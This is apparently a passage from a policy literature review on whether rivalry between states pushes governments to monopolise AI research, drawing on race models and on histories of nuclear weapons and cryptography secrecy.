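Secrecy would make restraint between countries harder still. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two companies would hold back without a government forcing them to. Both are in danger whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research. The companies race when this danger is low, but when it is high, the leader pauses until safety research catches up. At levels in between, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can temporarily hide their progress, because one that secretly continues can build a lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and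 China. If so, a secret national project would weaken restraint between the two countries even if it ended competition at home.

Gan finds that complete openness would instead slow companies down, because if every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would move at the pace set by the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and only in part, and what they publish also helps foreign rivals. *The Manhattan Trap* goes further and argues that a race between states to build superintelligence would be self-defeating.

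### States as single developers

Most models of international races treat a state as a single developer, which is a more serious weakness here than their invented numbers. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, each state has a capability, chooses how safe to be and then uses the technology. The state already meets two of the three tests, because it performs the research and controls access to the results. Only information varies, and the modeller rather than the state decides what each side knows. Such a model can show how two state monopolies would behave towards each other, but it cannot show that rivalry creates them.

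The assumption also leaves out disagreements within a country. A company may want to race when its government would prefer to wait, or may refuse to build a weapon that its government wants. Smith cites critics of Richardson who explain arms programmes mostly by national policy and domestic interest groups rather than by foreign rivalry.

Newer work on states often still treats each state as a single actor. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), two economies each act as one player. Each values its own AI capability minus a multiple of its opponent's, and both then cut safety to the minimum. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, break a nation's AI power down into chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, but they also have each nation choose its strategy as a unit.

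Other models have companies but no rival states. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a 2020 model by Naudé and Dimitri in which developers race inside one country. The government can tax development and buy from developers to encourage them to cooperate and reduce the risk, so it does not need to take over the research. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary regulator that would match competing developers for cooperation. It leaves national programmes as an open problem, since a government could bypass the regulator or push its own companies to ignore it.

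*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) comes closest to modelling both layers, using a set of games in which companies and states are separate players. Sometimes the companies raced while governments left them alone, and sometimes states raced directly. In most games, states raced through companies, by funding them, buying their services or forming partnerships with them. That resembles the American system that Weiss describes, in which agencies get what they want from private firms. Games reflect what the players and designers already believe, so this is weak evidence about real governments, although the players could have chosen direct control and more often did not.

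None of the formal models described here tests whether competition leads to state monopoly. Such a test would need a model in which a government decides whether to take over its companies while it watches another government make the same decision. The model would also have to include what the government might lose by taking them over, such as the companies' expertise.

### Whether AI development is a race

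All these models of technology races depend on a prize for coming first. Smith cites the historian Joseph Maiolo's objection that arms races, unlike athletic races, have no clear start or finish line. The objection is stronger for AI if laggards can catch up quickly, because coming second is then less of a disadvantage. In the models this means lower enmity, and so less reason to take risks or accept the drawbacks of a national project.

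In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) denies that there is a single race. Freely available models have repeatedly caught up with the best ones within months, so most countries can get AI that is good enough without building their own frontier model. But Späth makes an exception for the United States and China, the two countries where state control would matter most, and calls their contest "genuinely first-past-the-post".

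*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all races. It also points out that many of the worst dangers of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and users, whereas nuclear powers are less exposed to accidents with their own arsenals. Stafford and colleagues found that their main results still held when a disaster harmed only the state that caused it. This was because each state still feared losing, even though bearing the harm alone might seem to give it a reason to be careful whatever its rival did.

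Even those who accept the word "race" disagree about what it means. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) does not impose a definition on its contributors, and it cites an article that counts five separate races between the United States and China. Sarah Kreps argues that a fast and transparent race could be safer than a long period in which neither side knows what the other has. Miles Brundage replies that speed itself makes companies and countries cut corners. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would set standards to keep military AI distinct from civilian AI. Companies would be parties in their own right, with commercial reasons to join.

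In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, regardless of its real state. A government that believes the race has a finish line may therefore behave as the models predict even if there isn't one. Companies that want to avoid government control may contribute to that belief, since they use the talk of a race that Abiri describes.

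## How governments choose between running, regulating and buying research

A government that takes over research may lose the expertise of the people already doing it. In *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, Johansen and Kruck (2025) make that loss central to a theory of how governments control private experts.

Realist scholars expect a threatened state to build its own laboratories so that it does not depend on companies. Market-oriented scholars expect light rules, because companies innovate faster than officials can. Adam Thierer offers this market view as advice in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where he notes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for political control. A third group expects each country to keep its established approach. Johansen and Kruck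 argue that none of these earlier, simpler predictions fits the United States, which has changed its approach several times since the 1990s.

### Why experts lose value under control

The theory builds on work about governing through other people. *The governor's dilemma*, by Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, starts from the point that nobody can govern alone. A government needs outside experts, but more capable experts have more leverage over it. If it constrains them, they have less room to develop and use their skills.

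Economists usually treat this as a problem of information, since an expert knows more than the client and can hide poor work. *Competence versus control* describes a deeper problem of power. A government that could see everything a company did would still struggle to control it if no one else could do the work.

In military research, a government worries that a company will make too little effort, or will develop or sell something against the government's wishes, perhaps to a rival state. Strict rules reduce both dangers, but they also have drawbacks. Johansen and Kruck point out that armed forces value software companies partly because these companies differ from traditional arms makers, which innovate for a single customer. A software company that has to work like an arms maker may lose that advantage. Export bans can also reduce its foreign sales.

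### Four modes of control

Johansen and Kruck distinguish four ways governments control private experts. These differ in whether the government commands or persuades, and in whether it builds up its own resources or writes rules for others.

- **Centralised capacity-building:** the government builds its own laboratories and staff so that it can do without private experts.
- **Collaborative capacity-building:** it pools its resources with those of companies and gives them a stake in continuing to work together. The relationship that Weiss describes between American agencies and firms is close to this.
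- **Hard regulation:** it sets binding rules, checks whether companies follow them and punishes those that do not.
- **Soft regulation:** it relies on voluntary guidelines and lets companies regulate themselves.

Buying research counts as regulation in this scheme because a contract sets rules, and the government can stop paying if the company breaks them. The rules may be strict or loose.

The choice depends on how fast the technology is changing and how strong the rivalry with other states is. Private experts are more valuable when the technology changes fast, because officials cannot keep up with them. Strong rivalry makes government control more valuable, because a company's interests may conflict with the country's, for instance when the company wants to sell to a rival state.

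| | Moderate rivalry | Strong rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate technical change** | Collaborative capacity-building | Centralised capacity-building |
| **Fast technical change** | Soft regulation | Hard regulation |

The right-hand column matters most for the claim that security competition leads states to monopolise research. Strong rivalry leads to state laboratories only when the technology changes at a moderate pace. When the technology changes fast, a government that relied on its own staff would fall behind, so the government leaves the research with companies and regulates them strictly.

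On the three tests, only centralised capacity-building changes who performs the research. Hard regulation mainly gives the government more say over access, though it could also cover publication. If the theory is right, growing rivalry over a fast-moving technology should therefore lead to much less than a state monopoly.

Johansen and Kruck do not expect any of these arrangements to last, because under each one governments give up some expertise or some control, and officials who regret the loss will try something else.

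### Autonomous weapons from the 1990s to the early 2020s

Johansen and Kruck tested the theory on American research into autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. They measured rivalry by the relative size of American and Chinese military spending and by how far American officials believed that China wanted to overturn the existing order. They measured technical change by the computing power used to train AI, the number of AI patents worldwide and reports of breakthroughs. They said in advance that they would reject the theory if these measures did not match the form of control the government chose. They also looked for official documents that linked rivalry or new technology to that choice.

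In the 1990s the United States spent about thirteen times as much on its military as China did, and many American policymakers hoped to draw China into an American-led order. AI was recovering from a slump. As the theory predicts, the government worked alongside companies and universities, mainly through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative (1983–1993) failed to produce the general AI it had aimed for, and the military abandoned an early weapon meant to circle over an area and find its own targets.

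Technology moved faster in the 2000s, and the yearly number of AI patents almost tripled between 2000 and 2010. American officials still saw China mainly as an economic competitor, and the government turned to soft regulation. DARPA offered prizes for self-driving vehicles that could cross difficult ground, and AI companies largely set their own rules. Private research flourished, but the Pentagon had trouble turning it into weapons. The Future Combat Systems programme was meant to link crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and the Army treated its main contractor, Boeing, almost as a partner. Pentagon leaders found this arrangement hard to oversee and eventually cancelled the programme.

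The third phase began in the mid-2010s. American military spending was about seven times China's in 2010 but only 3.7 times in 2015. AI patents levelled off for several years and dipped around 2016. The Pentagon tried to build up its own capacity. Under its Third Offset Strategy, a plan to keep its military lead through new technology, most of the extra research money went to internal agencies. In 2018 the Pentagon also created a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to coordinate its AI work.

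This attempt went badly too. The Navy changed its requirements for a combat drone so often that it ended up with a plan for a refuelling aircraft. Some Pentagon staff resisted change or lacked expertise, and private companies were better at attracting skilled people.

In the early 2020s the spending ratio barely moved, but American officials had come to see China as a direct threat to security at home. The number of AI patents rose by 62.7 per cent between 2021 and 2022. In 2023 companies produced more than 70 per cent of new foundation models (large AI models that users can adapt to many tasks). The government bought more from private companies and regulated them more strictly. It drew up a list of approved drones, tightened testing, stopped agencies from buying Chinese drones and banned exports of advanced AI chips to China. American chip makers complained that the export ban would help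 their competitors. Johansen and Kruck think it is too early to judge this phase, but they doubt it will last.

Party politics does not explain the sequence well. Soft regulation began under George W. Bush, a Republican, and continued under Barack Obama, a Democrat. The attempt to build state capacity started in Obama's second term and peaked under Donald Trump, although one might expect a Republican to prefer private business. Lobbying does not explain the sequence either, since the export controls hurt leading American companies.

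### How strong the evidence is

The realist prediction fits one of the four phases and the market prediction fits another, which favours a theory that covers both. But the evidence comes from one field in one country, and each combination of rivalry and technical change occurred only once. Johansen and Kruck chose the United States as a typical case to demonstrate the theory, and they accept that this limits how far the findings apply elsewhere.

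The phases also overlap. Johansen and Kruck count the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body first chaired by a former head of Google's parent company, as part of soft regulation. The Pentagon set it up in 2016, two years after announcing the Third Offset Strategy, which Johansen and Kruck count as centralised capacity-building. They also do not say how small the spending gap must be for rivalry to count as strong. The gap narrowed from thirteenfold to sevenfold during the period in which they rate rivalry as moderate.

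Johansen and Kruck's measures of technical change raise a more serious problem. Their patent figures cover AI of every kind and capture little secret military work. The figures also make progress in the late 2010s look slow, though other evidence suggests it was fast. Leung (2019), in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, describes major advances in those years, including AlphaGo's victory over a world champion at the board game Go in 2016. Venture capital investment in AI companies grew almost fivefold between 2013 and 2017. Johansen and Kruck also write that the computing power used in training was doubling every 3.4 months by the early 2020s, but that figure comes from a 2018 OpenAI analysis of the years since 2012.

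If AI was moving fast in the late 2010s, the theory should have predicted hard regulation, but the Pentagon instead tried to build its own capacity, as a realist would expect. Its inability to replace the private experts still supports the idea of a trade-off. On this reading, the theory is better at explaining why state control disappoints than at predicting when governments will try it.

Disappointment with earlier failures may also explain the sequence, with rivalry and technology playing little part. If officials respond to each failure by trying something different, they will keep changing course whatever China does. The four modes may also not cover every case, because part-ownership does not fit neatly into any of them. In November 2026 the American government held stakes in 40 companies. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) calls these stakes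 bids for control.

### Leung's life cycle of a technology

In Leung's model, state control of a technology depends on how mature it is. The model covers strategic general-purpose technologies, which have many uses, could create great economic value and could substantially affect national security. Of its three actors, the state wants economic growth, military leadership and protection from risks, firms want profit, and researchers want to pursue their research.

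In the first phase, the government pays for most of the research because private investors find it too uncertain. Universities and government laboratories do the work. In the second phase, the commercial value becomes clear, private investors put money in and firms take the lead. The technology also spreads abroad.

In the third phase, a few large firms dominate the market, and the government worries more about risks. An accident, an attack or a stronger foreign rival may prompt it to act. By then it no longer leads in funding or expertise, but it can still make laws. Leung therefore expects it to buy what it needs from firms and to restrict what they and researchers can send abroad.

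In the model, a government normally loses technical leadership as a technology develops. Late in that development, it could control publication and access, but it would be badly placed to take over the research itself.

Leung found that much of the model fitted the American history of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. In all three fields, private funding grew in importance, firms became better at innovation and the government came to depend on commercial products. The government also used export controls in each field, although cryptography firms later got theirs loosened.

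Aerospace fitted the model least well. The government remained an essential customer, and even newer companies such as SpaceX competed for its contracts. The government's money therefore mattered for longer, and it kept more power over firms. Aerospace law was strict from early on, so it did not tighten over time as the model predicts. Most researchers worked for the state or its contractors and had few open conflicts with either.

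Biotechnology began as a civilian field. The government first supported it mainly for economic reasons and later became more concerned about its risks. Military interest also came late, partly because of the international ban on biological weapons. Cryptography began inside the NSA, so the government initially put security first and gave little weight to economic growth. Contrary to the model, the law did not greatly constrain academic cryptographers.

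The model was weakest on public opinion. Leung had expected the public to turn against firms that sold technology to the government, but this happened only in cryptography. Firms that did not sell to the public had less reason to care what it thought. She had also expected researchers to clash with firms over ethics, but they did so only in biotechnology, where they disagreed about patents and openness.

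Leung concludes from these exceptions that it matters whether a technology has military or civilian origins, and whether the government is a major customer. She suggests that a government may try harder to stop the spread of a technology with military origins, but says three cases are too few to test this.

The good fit is weaker evidence for the model because Leung used the same cases to refine it. She rated nuclear technology high for both economic value and security, but left it out because it has too few uses to count as general-purpose. Her sample therefore cannot show how often states monopolise strategic technologies, since it excludes one of the most likely examples. She also left out microprocessors, which she rated low for security three years before the United States restricted chip sales to China.

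### Predictions for AI

Leung classes AI as a technology with civilian origins, since universities and then companies made most of the early advances. In 2019 she made three main predictions:

- **The government will restrict AI firms and researchers by law, especially through export controls.** She expected these controls to work poorly on software, as they had in cryptography, and to meet resistance from firms and scientists. A senior Pentagon official has since threatened to use export controls against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*.
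- **Firms will divide over whether to work with the military.** In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, after more than 4,000 employees protested. Anduril, a defence technology company, later began work on the project.
- **Researchers will lose influence.** Leung expected firms to gain power over them through funding, and the government to limit their movement and publications through visa rules or reviews before publication. She saw Google's retreat as a likely exception. In the same year Amazon went on selling facial recognition software to government customers despite protests from its staff.

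In these predictions, the government gains power over publication and access while firms continue to do the research. Leung warned that AI might break this pattern, either because companies could become more powerful than any before them or because rivalry with China could allow the American government to direct its industry much more closely than in the past.

### When private expertise is missing

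Leung's model and Johansen and Kruck's theory both predict strict laws and private laboratories when rivalry is strong and firms already dominate a fast-moving technology. But if progress slows while rivalry stays strong, Johansen and Kruck would expect the government to build its own laboratories, whereas Leung would expect it to keep buying from firms because it has lost the ability to compete with them. The Pentagon tried to build up its own capacity in the late 2010s but could not do without private experts, which gives some support to both views.

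Both accounts depend on firms having expertise that the government lacks. Johansen and Kruck say that the trade-off disappears if a country has so little private expertise that its government sees no point in pursuing it. Early aerospace came close to this. During the space race the United States faced a strong rival and fast-moving technology, conditions that in their table lead to hard regulation of private experts. But firms could develop satellites only with government money and support, and aerospace researchers worked entirely on projects of military value. The government had much less reason to limit its control because there was no independent industry to lose.

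## Nuclear research, the closest case to a full monopoly

When chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, there was no nuclear industry that a government could lose by taking control of the research. Scientists worked in ordinary laboratories and published their results freely. Less than eight years later, the American government owned every plant in the country that could make the material for a bomb, and claimed control over all information about how to build one. Physicists rather than officials had taken the first steps towards secrecy.

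### How physicists came to censor themselves

In fission, a neutron splits the nucleus of an atom. If each split releases enough neutrons to split more nuclei, a chain reaction follows, which can drive a reactor or a bomb. Leó Szilard thought of a chain reaction in 1933 and feared what Nazi Germany might do with one. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes Szilard's long campaign for secrecy. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another, but few colleagues were interested. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" when Szilard raised the idea again in 1939.

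In March 1939 the Columbia physicists estimated that each fission released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction seem just possible. Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication. Szilard's allies then asked Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris to do the same. They proposed that physicists submit papers to establish who had made a discovery first, but that journals delay printing them. Leading British physicists supported the plan.

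Joliot refused because his team believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement. They also feared that they would struggle to raise money for developing nuclear power if others published first. In April they published their own estimate of three to four neutrons. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research programmes followed.

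The American government did not want to act as censor. At a meeting of its uranium committee in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. That June, as France fell, the physicist Gregory Breit asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. Within weeks the scientists' committee controlled publication of all American fission research, with no government participation.

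This secrecy probably hindered German work on a reactor. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for one, and Columbia kept the result secret. German scientists measured carbon's absorption wrongly and relied on heavy water instead, which they never had enough of. But according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), the secrecy also alerted the Soviets, who realised that the Americans must be working on a bomb when the names of well-known physicists disappeared from the journals.

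Fear of a rival clearly came before secrecy in nuclear research. But that fear led scientists to control publication more than two years before the government made a serious effort to build a bomb.

### The Manhattan Project

The United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in its first three years of official support, and more than a hundred times as much in the three years from September 1942. The country had entered the war by then, but Ord also stresses a British report that concluded a bomb was practical. The head of the American committee had filed the report away without showing it to his scientists, and they learned of the results only when a physicist from the British programme flew over to ask why nobody had replied.

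The Army ran the new effort, known as the Manhattan Project. Advocates of a government-run AI project have since borrowed the name. Plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, reactors at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and a laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bombs. The project had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, according to *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013). Oak Ridge accounted for 63 per cent of this, Hanford for 21 per cent and Los Alamos for 4 per cent. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, argues that the project was more a feat of industrial production than of scientific research.

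It employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944. Because many workers left and others replaced them, about half a million people worked on it during the war, or one American in 250, as Wellerstein (2013) estimates in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*

The peak figure includes only contractors' employees. The University of California ran Los Alamos, the chemical company DuPont built and ran Hanford, and Union Carbide ran the largest plant at Oak Ridge. The government owned the plants, controlled publication and decided who could use the results, but relied on firms and universities to do most of the work. This let it use their expertise while controlling them tightly, which should be difficult under Johansen and Kruck's competence–control trade-off. The government could do this partly because the contractors had no other customer for a bomb.

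### The Atomic Energy Act and the born-secret rule

Congress turned this wartime arrangement into peacetime law in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. A new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, owned all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country. Only the Commission could own plants able to make enough of either for a bomb within a reasonable time. Firms could run these plants under contract, subject to frequent inspection. Americans could not help make these materials abroad, and anyone trading in more than small amounts of uranium needed a licence. Section 11 of the Act cancelled patents on inventions useful only for making bomb material or weapons, with compensation for the owners.

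The government controlled nuclear research less tightly than production. Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission to support private research and to supply independent scientists with nuclear material, as long as nobody received enough for a weapon.

The rules on information went further. The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing their material or using that material for power. It applied no matter who had produced the data. According to a review in Physics World, Wellerstein points out in his book *Restricted Data* that the law could therefore be read as making such information "born secret", or classified from the moment it exists. A private citizen who worked out a bomb design at home could not lawfully publish it.

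In the book, Wellerstein treats nuclear secrecy as a "regime", which Rindzevičiūtė (2023), in *Roundtable 15-11*, explains as the ideas, activities and organisations that try to make secrecy real. A rule on paper is only one part of this, and the practical parts often failed. During the war, security officers at Los Alamos read letters and listened to telephone calls but caught no spies there, as Wellerstein (2015) notes in *Why spy?*

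### The Soviet closed cities

The Soviet monopoly was more complete. From 1946 Soviet scientists designed weapons at Sarov, a town about 400 kilometres east of Moscow. The government fenced it off, removed it from maps and gave it the code name Arzamas-16. Another closed city, Chelyabinsk-40 in the Urals, made plutonium. Residents needed permission to enter or leave. Soviet secrecy had been looser during the war, when the main laboratory was in Moscow. Ord recounts that a lost visiting physicist asked some children for directions, and one told him the laboratory was "over the fence where they're making the atomic bomb".

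The Soviet state had a full monopoly at home by all three tests. But it owned almost all industry and employed almost all scientists anyway, so its control of nuclear research is weak evidence that security competition leads to monopoly. The closed cities are better evidence, because the government did not fence off ordinary factories in the same way.

### Civil nuclear power and the Progressive case

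The United States loosened its control while the rivalry was still growing. In 1954 Congress replaced the 1946 Act with Public Law 703, which let private companies build and own nuclear reactors under government permits and licences. The government kept ownership of the fuel for another ten years, and Restricted Data remained secret by default, although the commission could now declassify whole categories of it.

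The Soviet Union had tested a bomb that used fusion only a year earlier. If stronger rivalry always meant tighter control, Congress should have tightened control instead. It may have acted as it did because the Cold War rivals were also competing for leadership in civil reactors. If so, rivalry can lead a government to share a technology with industry as well as to take it over.

The born-secret rule faced its main test in court in 1979. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by the activist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance or access to Restricted Data, according to *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* in Physics Today. He had used public sources. The Department of Energy won a temporary court order against publication. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the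 magazine then published the article. No higher court decided whether the born-secret rule violates the constitutional right to free speech. The government delayed publication for some months but could not stop outsiders from working out the same ideas.

### Four years as the only nuclear power

The American monopoly on the bomb lasted from the first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. Britain first tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Two senior managers of American wartime science, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Most officials expected a longer lead, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) show in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the high-grade uranium to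 build a bomb quickly.

The United States and Britain had tried to secure the uranium supply, and by the end of the war they controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore. But low-grade ore is common, and Soviet troops also found uranium in Germany. Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet programme, said that this find brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year.

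Ord reports that estimates of the time saved by Soviet spying usually range from one to two years. The historian Richard Rhodes estimates two years, mainly because spies revealed in 1943 that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb. Without the spies, the Soviets might not have learned this until the Americans made it public in August 1945. Spies including the physicist Klaus Fuchs later supplied detailed plans of the plutonium bomb. If these estimates are right, the monopoly would have lasted five or six years without espionage.

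Soviet scientists also made important discoveries of their own. They worked out that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons, which the American programme had missed for two years until the British pointed it out. They had correctly measured the properties of graphite, a form of carbon, and published the result in 1940. Once they learned from espionage that a reactor could run on natural uranium, they almost immediately found the best arrangement. Kurchatov used American documents partly to check his own team's results, according to a recollection by the physicist Roald Sagdeev in *Notes on Dark Sun*.

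Accounts differ on how much the Americans gave away openly. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government published the Smyth Report, an official description of the project. Groves wanted it to make clear what scientists could and could not discuss. Zaidi and Dafoe call it especially helpful to the Soviets, who printed 30,000 copies in translation. Ord thinks it mostly confirmed what Soviet spies had already reported.

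A rival that had documents on how to build the bomb still needed the factories to make it. Wellerstein cites an estimate that about 600,000 people worked on the Soviet bomb, and one historian thinks it cost more than the American one. The American lead therefore depended heavily on how fast a rival could build an industry, and secrecy could do little to change that.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed replacing national monopolies with an international one. An early version, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, would have given a United Nations authority ownership of the world's uranium and control of all dangerous nuclear work. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version that June. It left mining to private companies, removed the great powers' veto over punishments and began with a survey of Soviet resources. The Soviet Union responded with a plan to ban atomic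 weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, which would have disarmed only the United States. In the final vote that December, ten countries backed Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan, because there were more than enough reasons for it to fail. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to what its leaders saw as grave danger. Any sequence of steps also favoured one side. Under the sequence Baruch proposed, the Americans could have learned Soviet secrets and then withdrawn before giving up a single bomb. Many American officials valued the bomb too highly to part with it, and Stalin had already committed himself to building one.

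### What made a nuclear monopoly feasible

Four conditions made it practical for a government to control nuclear research. One case is not enough to tell whether a monopoly needs all four, but analysts can check whether each holds for another technology.

Nuclear materials were scarce. The American plutonium programme used about 500 tonnes of natural uranium, and a few governments could buy or seize most of the good ore. The United States and its allies controlled about 90 per cent of uranium, but the Soviet Union still had a bomb within four years. For another technology, one can ask what share of an essential input a government and its allies control, and how long rivals would need to find a substitute.

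The work also needed large, visible plants. Wellerstein cites a figure that Manhattan Project sites used roughly 0.9 per cent of the electricity generated in the United States. The relevant questions are how small a site can do the dangerous part of the work, and whether an inspector or a foreign intelligence service could find it. The answers can change. After the war, small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union developed centrifuges that enriched uranium about fifty times more efficiently than the wartime methods.

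Weapons developers had a single customer, since only a government could lawfully buy a bomb or had a use for one. A contractor that disliked the government's terms could leave, but could not sell the same work elsewhere. One can check for this condition by asking what share of the developers' income comes from their own government, and whether they would continue the work without that income.

Finally, nuclear technology had no early commercial market. Nuclear power was only a prospect in 1946, so Congress could reserve the main plants for the government without closing an existing business. This factor can be measured by how much private buyers and investors spend on the technology before the government tries to take control. Even the expectation of a market can matter, as it did when Joliot's team decided to publish.

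## Cryptography and cyber research

Cryptography meets almost none of the conditions that made a nuclear monopoly feasible. Researchers need no scarce material or large plant, and by the 1970s banks and computer companies wanted to buy their results. Even so, the NSA came close to a monopoly within the United States on all three tests for about 25 years after its founding in 1952. It employed most of the Americans who worked seriously on codes, kept their findings secret and decided who could use the machines they designed.

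American control also reached abroad. In 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments over the years. The agencies could read messages encrypted on many of these machines.

### A discovery made twice

Traditionally, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, which somebody had to deliver safely. In public-key cryptography, each person has two linked keys. Anyone can use the published key to lock a message, but only the private key can unlock it.

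James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical version in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another method soon afterwards. GCHQ told the NSA about the work but made little use of it, and kept it secret until December 1997.

By then the idea had been public for two decades, since Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published it in *New Directions in Cryptography* in 1976. The next year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised the RSA system, essentially the same one Cocks had found. They offered their report to any reader of *Scientific American* who sent a stamped envelope. The NSA no longer met the first test, because universities were now doing important research in the field.

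Private research could still be secret. IBM designed a cipher that became an American federal standard in 1977, and by 1974 its staff had found a powerful new way of analysing ciphers. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that IBM had kept this method secret after discussions with the NSA, because publishing it would have weakened the American advantage over other countries. Rivalry between states led to secrecy, but the NSA only had to persuade one company. Academics rediscovered the method around 1990.

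### Secrecy orders and voluntary review

The US government had difficulty restricting cryptography research at universities. In July 1977 an NSA employee warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that publishing papers on cryptography might break arms export laws. He wrote as a private citizen, and a Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own initiative. MIT still stopped distributing its report on the RSA encryption method for some months while it took legal advice. In 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that using these laws to stop scientists from publishing their own ideas about cryptography would violate the right to free speech.

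The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also lets the government forbid patent applicants to disclose their inventions, even if they paid for the work themselves. In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received such an order for an encryption device, as did a group of inventors in Seattle for a voice scrambler. They protested publicly, and the government withdrew both orders within months. It could not have used this power to keep RSA secret, because the inventors described their system in print before they applied for a patent.

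That year Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, said he wanted the agency to have the kind of authority over cryptography that the Department of Energy had over nuclear research. Congress never granted it. In 1981 a group of academics and officials proposed a voluntary system instead, in which researchers would send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers took part, and the agency objected to few papers.

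The voluntary system depended on the cooperation of everyone who had a copy of a paper. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on new ciphers. Somebody passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

By the early 1980s the agency met neither of the first two tests for the field as a whole, although it still controlled its own research. Its position weakened while the Cold War was intensifying, which counts against a simple link between rivalry and monopoly. Inman wanted more control, but free-speech law and the low cost of the research stood in the way.

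### The Clipper chip and the export rules

The NSA still had considerable influence over access. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls with a secret cipher that the NSA had designed. Two government agencies would each hold half of the key to every chip, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen in. Companies did not have to use the chip, and few customers wanted it. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could bypass the part that gave the government access. The administration soon gave up on the chip.

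The United States proposed Clipper when it had no great-power rival. Clipper's main advocates included the FBI, which wanted to keep its ability to tap criminals' telephones. Evidently, a government can want to control cryptography for domestic reasons alone.

Export rules lasted longer. American law treated strong encryption as a weapon, so software companies often sold a strong version at home and a weak one abroad, and complained that they would lose customers to foreign competitors. The government moved most commercial encryption off the weapons list in 1996 but kept many restrictions. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the export rules violated the free speech rights of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption software. The court withdrew that ruling so that more judges could hear the case, but before they did, the government changed the rules in January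 2000 to let companies export most encryption products after a single review.

After that, the NSA met none of the three tests for the field as a whole. In October 2000 the government chose a cipher by two Belgian researchers as its new standard, and in 2003 the NSA approved it for top-secret information.

The export rules ended during a period when Mearsheimer sees no great-power competition, which fits the claim that security competition drives state control. However, that claim does not explain the state's earlier losses of control. Leung's model, in which firms gain influence as a technology matures, explains the whole sequence better.

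The NSA could still try to influence public cryptography covertly. In 2013, documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden suggested that it had deliberately weakened a published standard for generating random numbers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian agency that had issued the standard, then advised people to stop using it.

### How governments acquire software flaws

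Software flaws, like weaknesses in ciphers, matter to governments because they can give access to a rival's secrets. A zero-day is a flaw that the product's maker does not yet know about. Independent researchers find many zero-days, and governments can buy them.

Charlie Miller, an American security researcher, described in 2007 how he had sold a software vulnerability to a US government agency for $50,000. According to a budget that Edward Snowden leaked, the NSA set aside $25.1 million for such purchases in 2013. By 2019 Zerodium, a broker that sold to governments, was offering up to $2.5 million for a way into Android phones. Sellers usually have to promise not to disclose the flaw. The government thus gains control over who can publish or use a single flaw, while the research stays in private hands.

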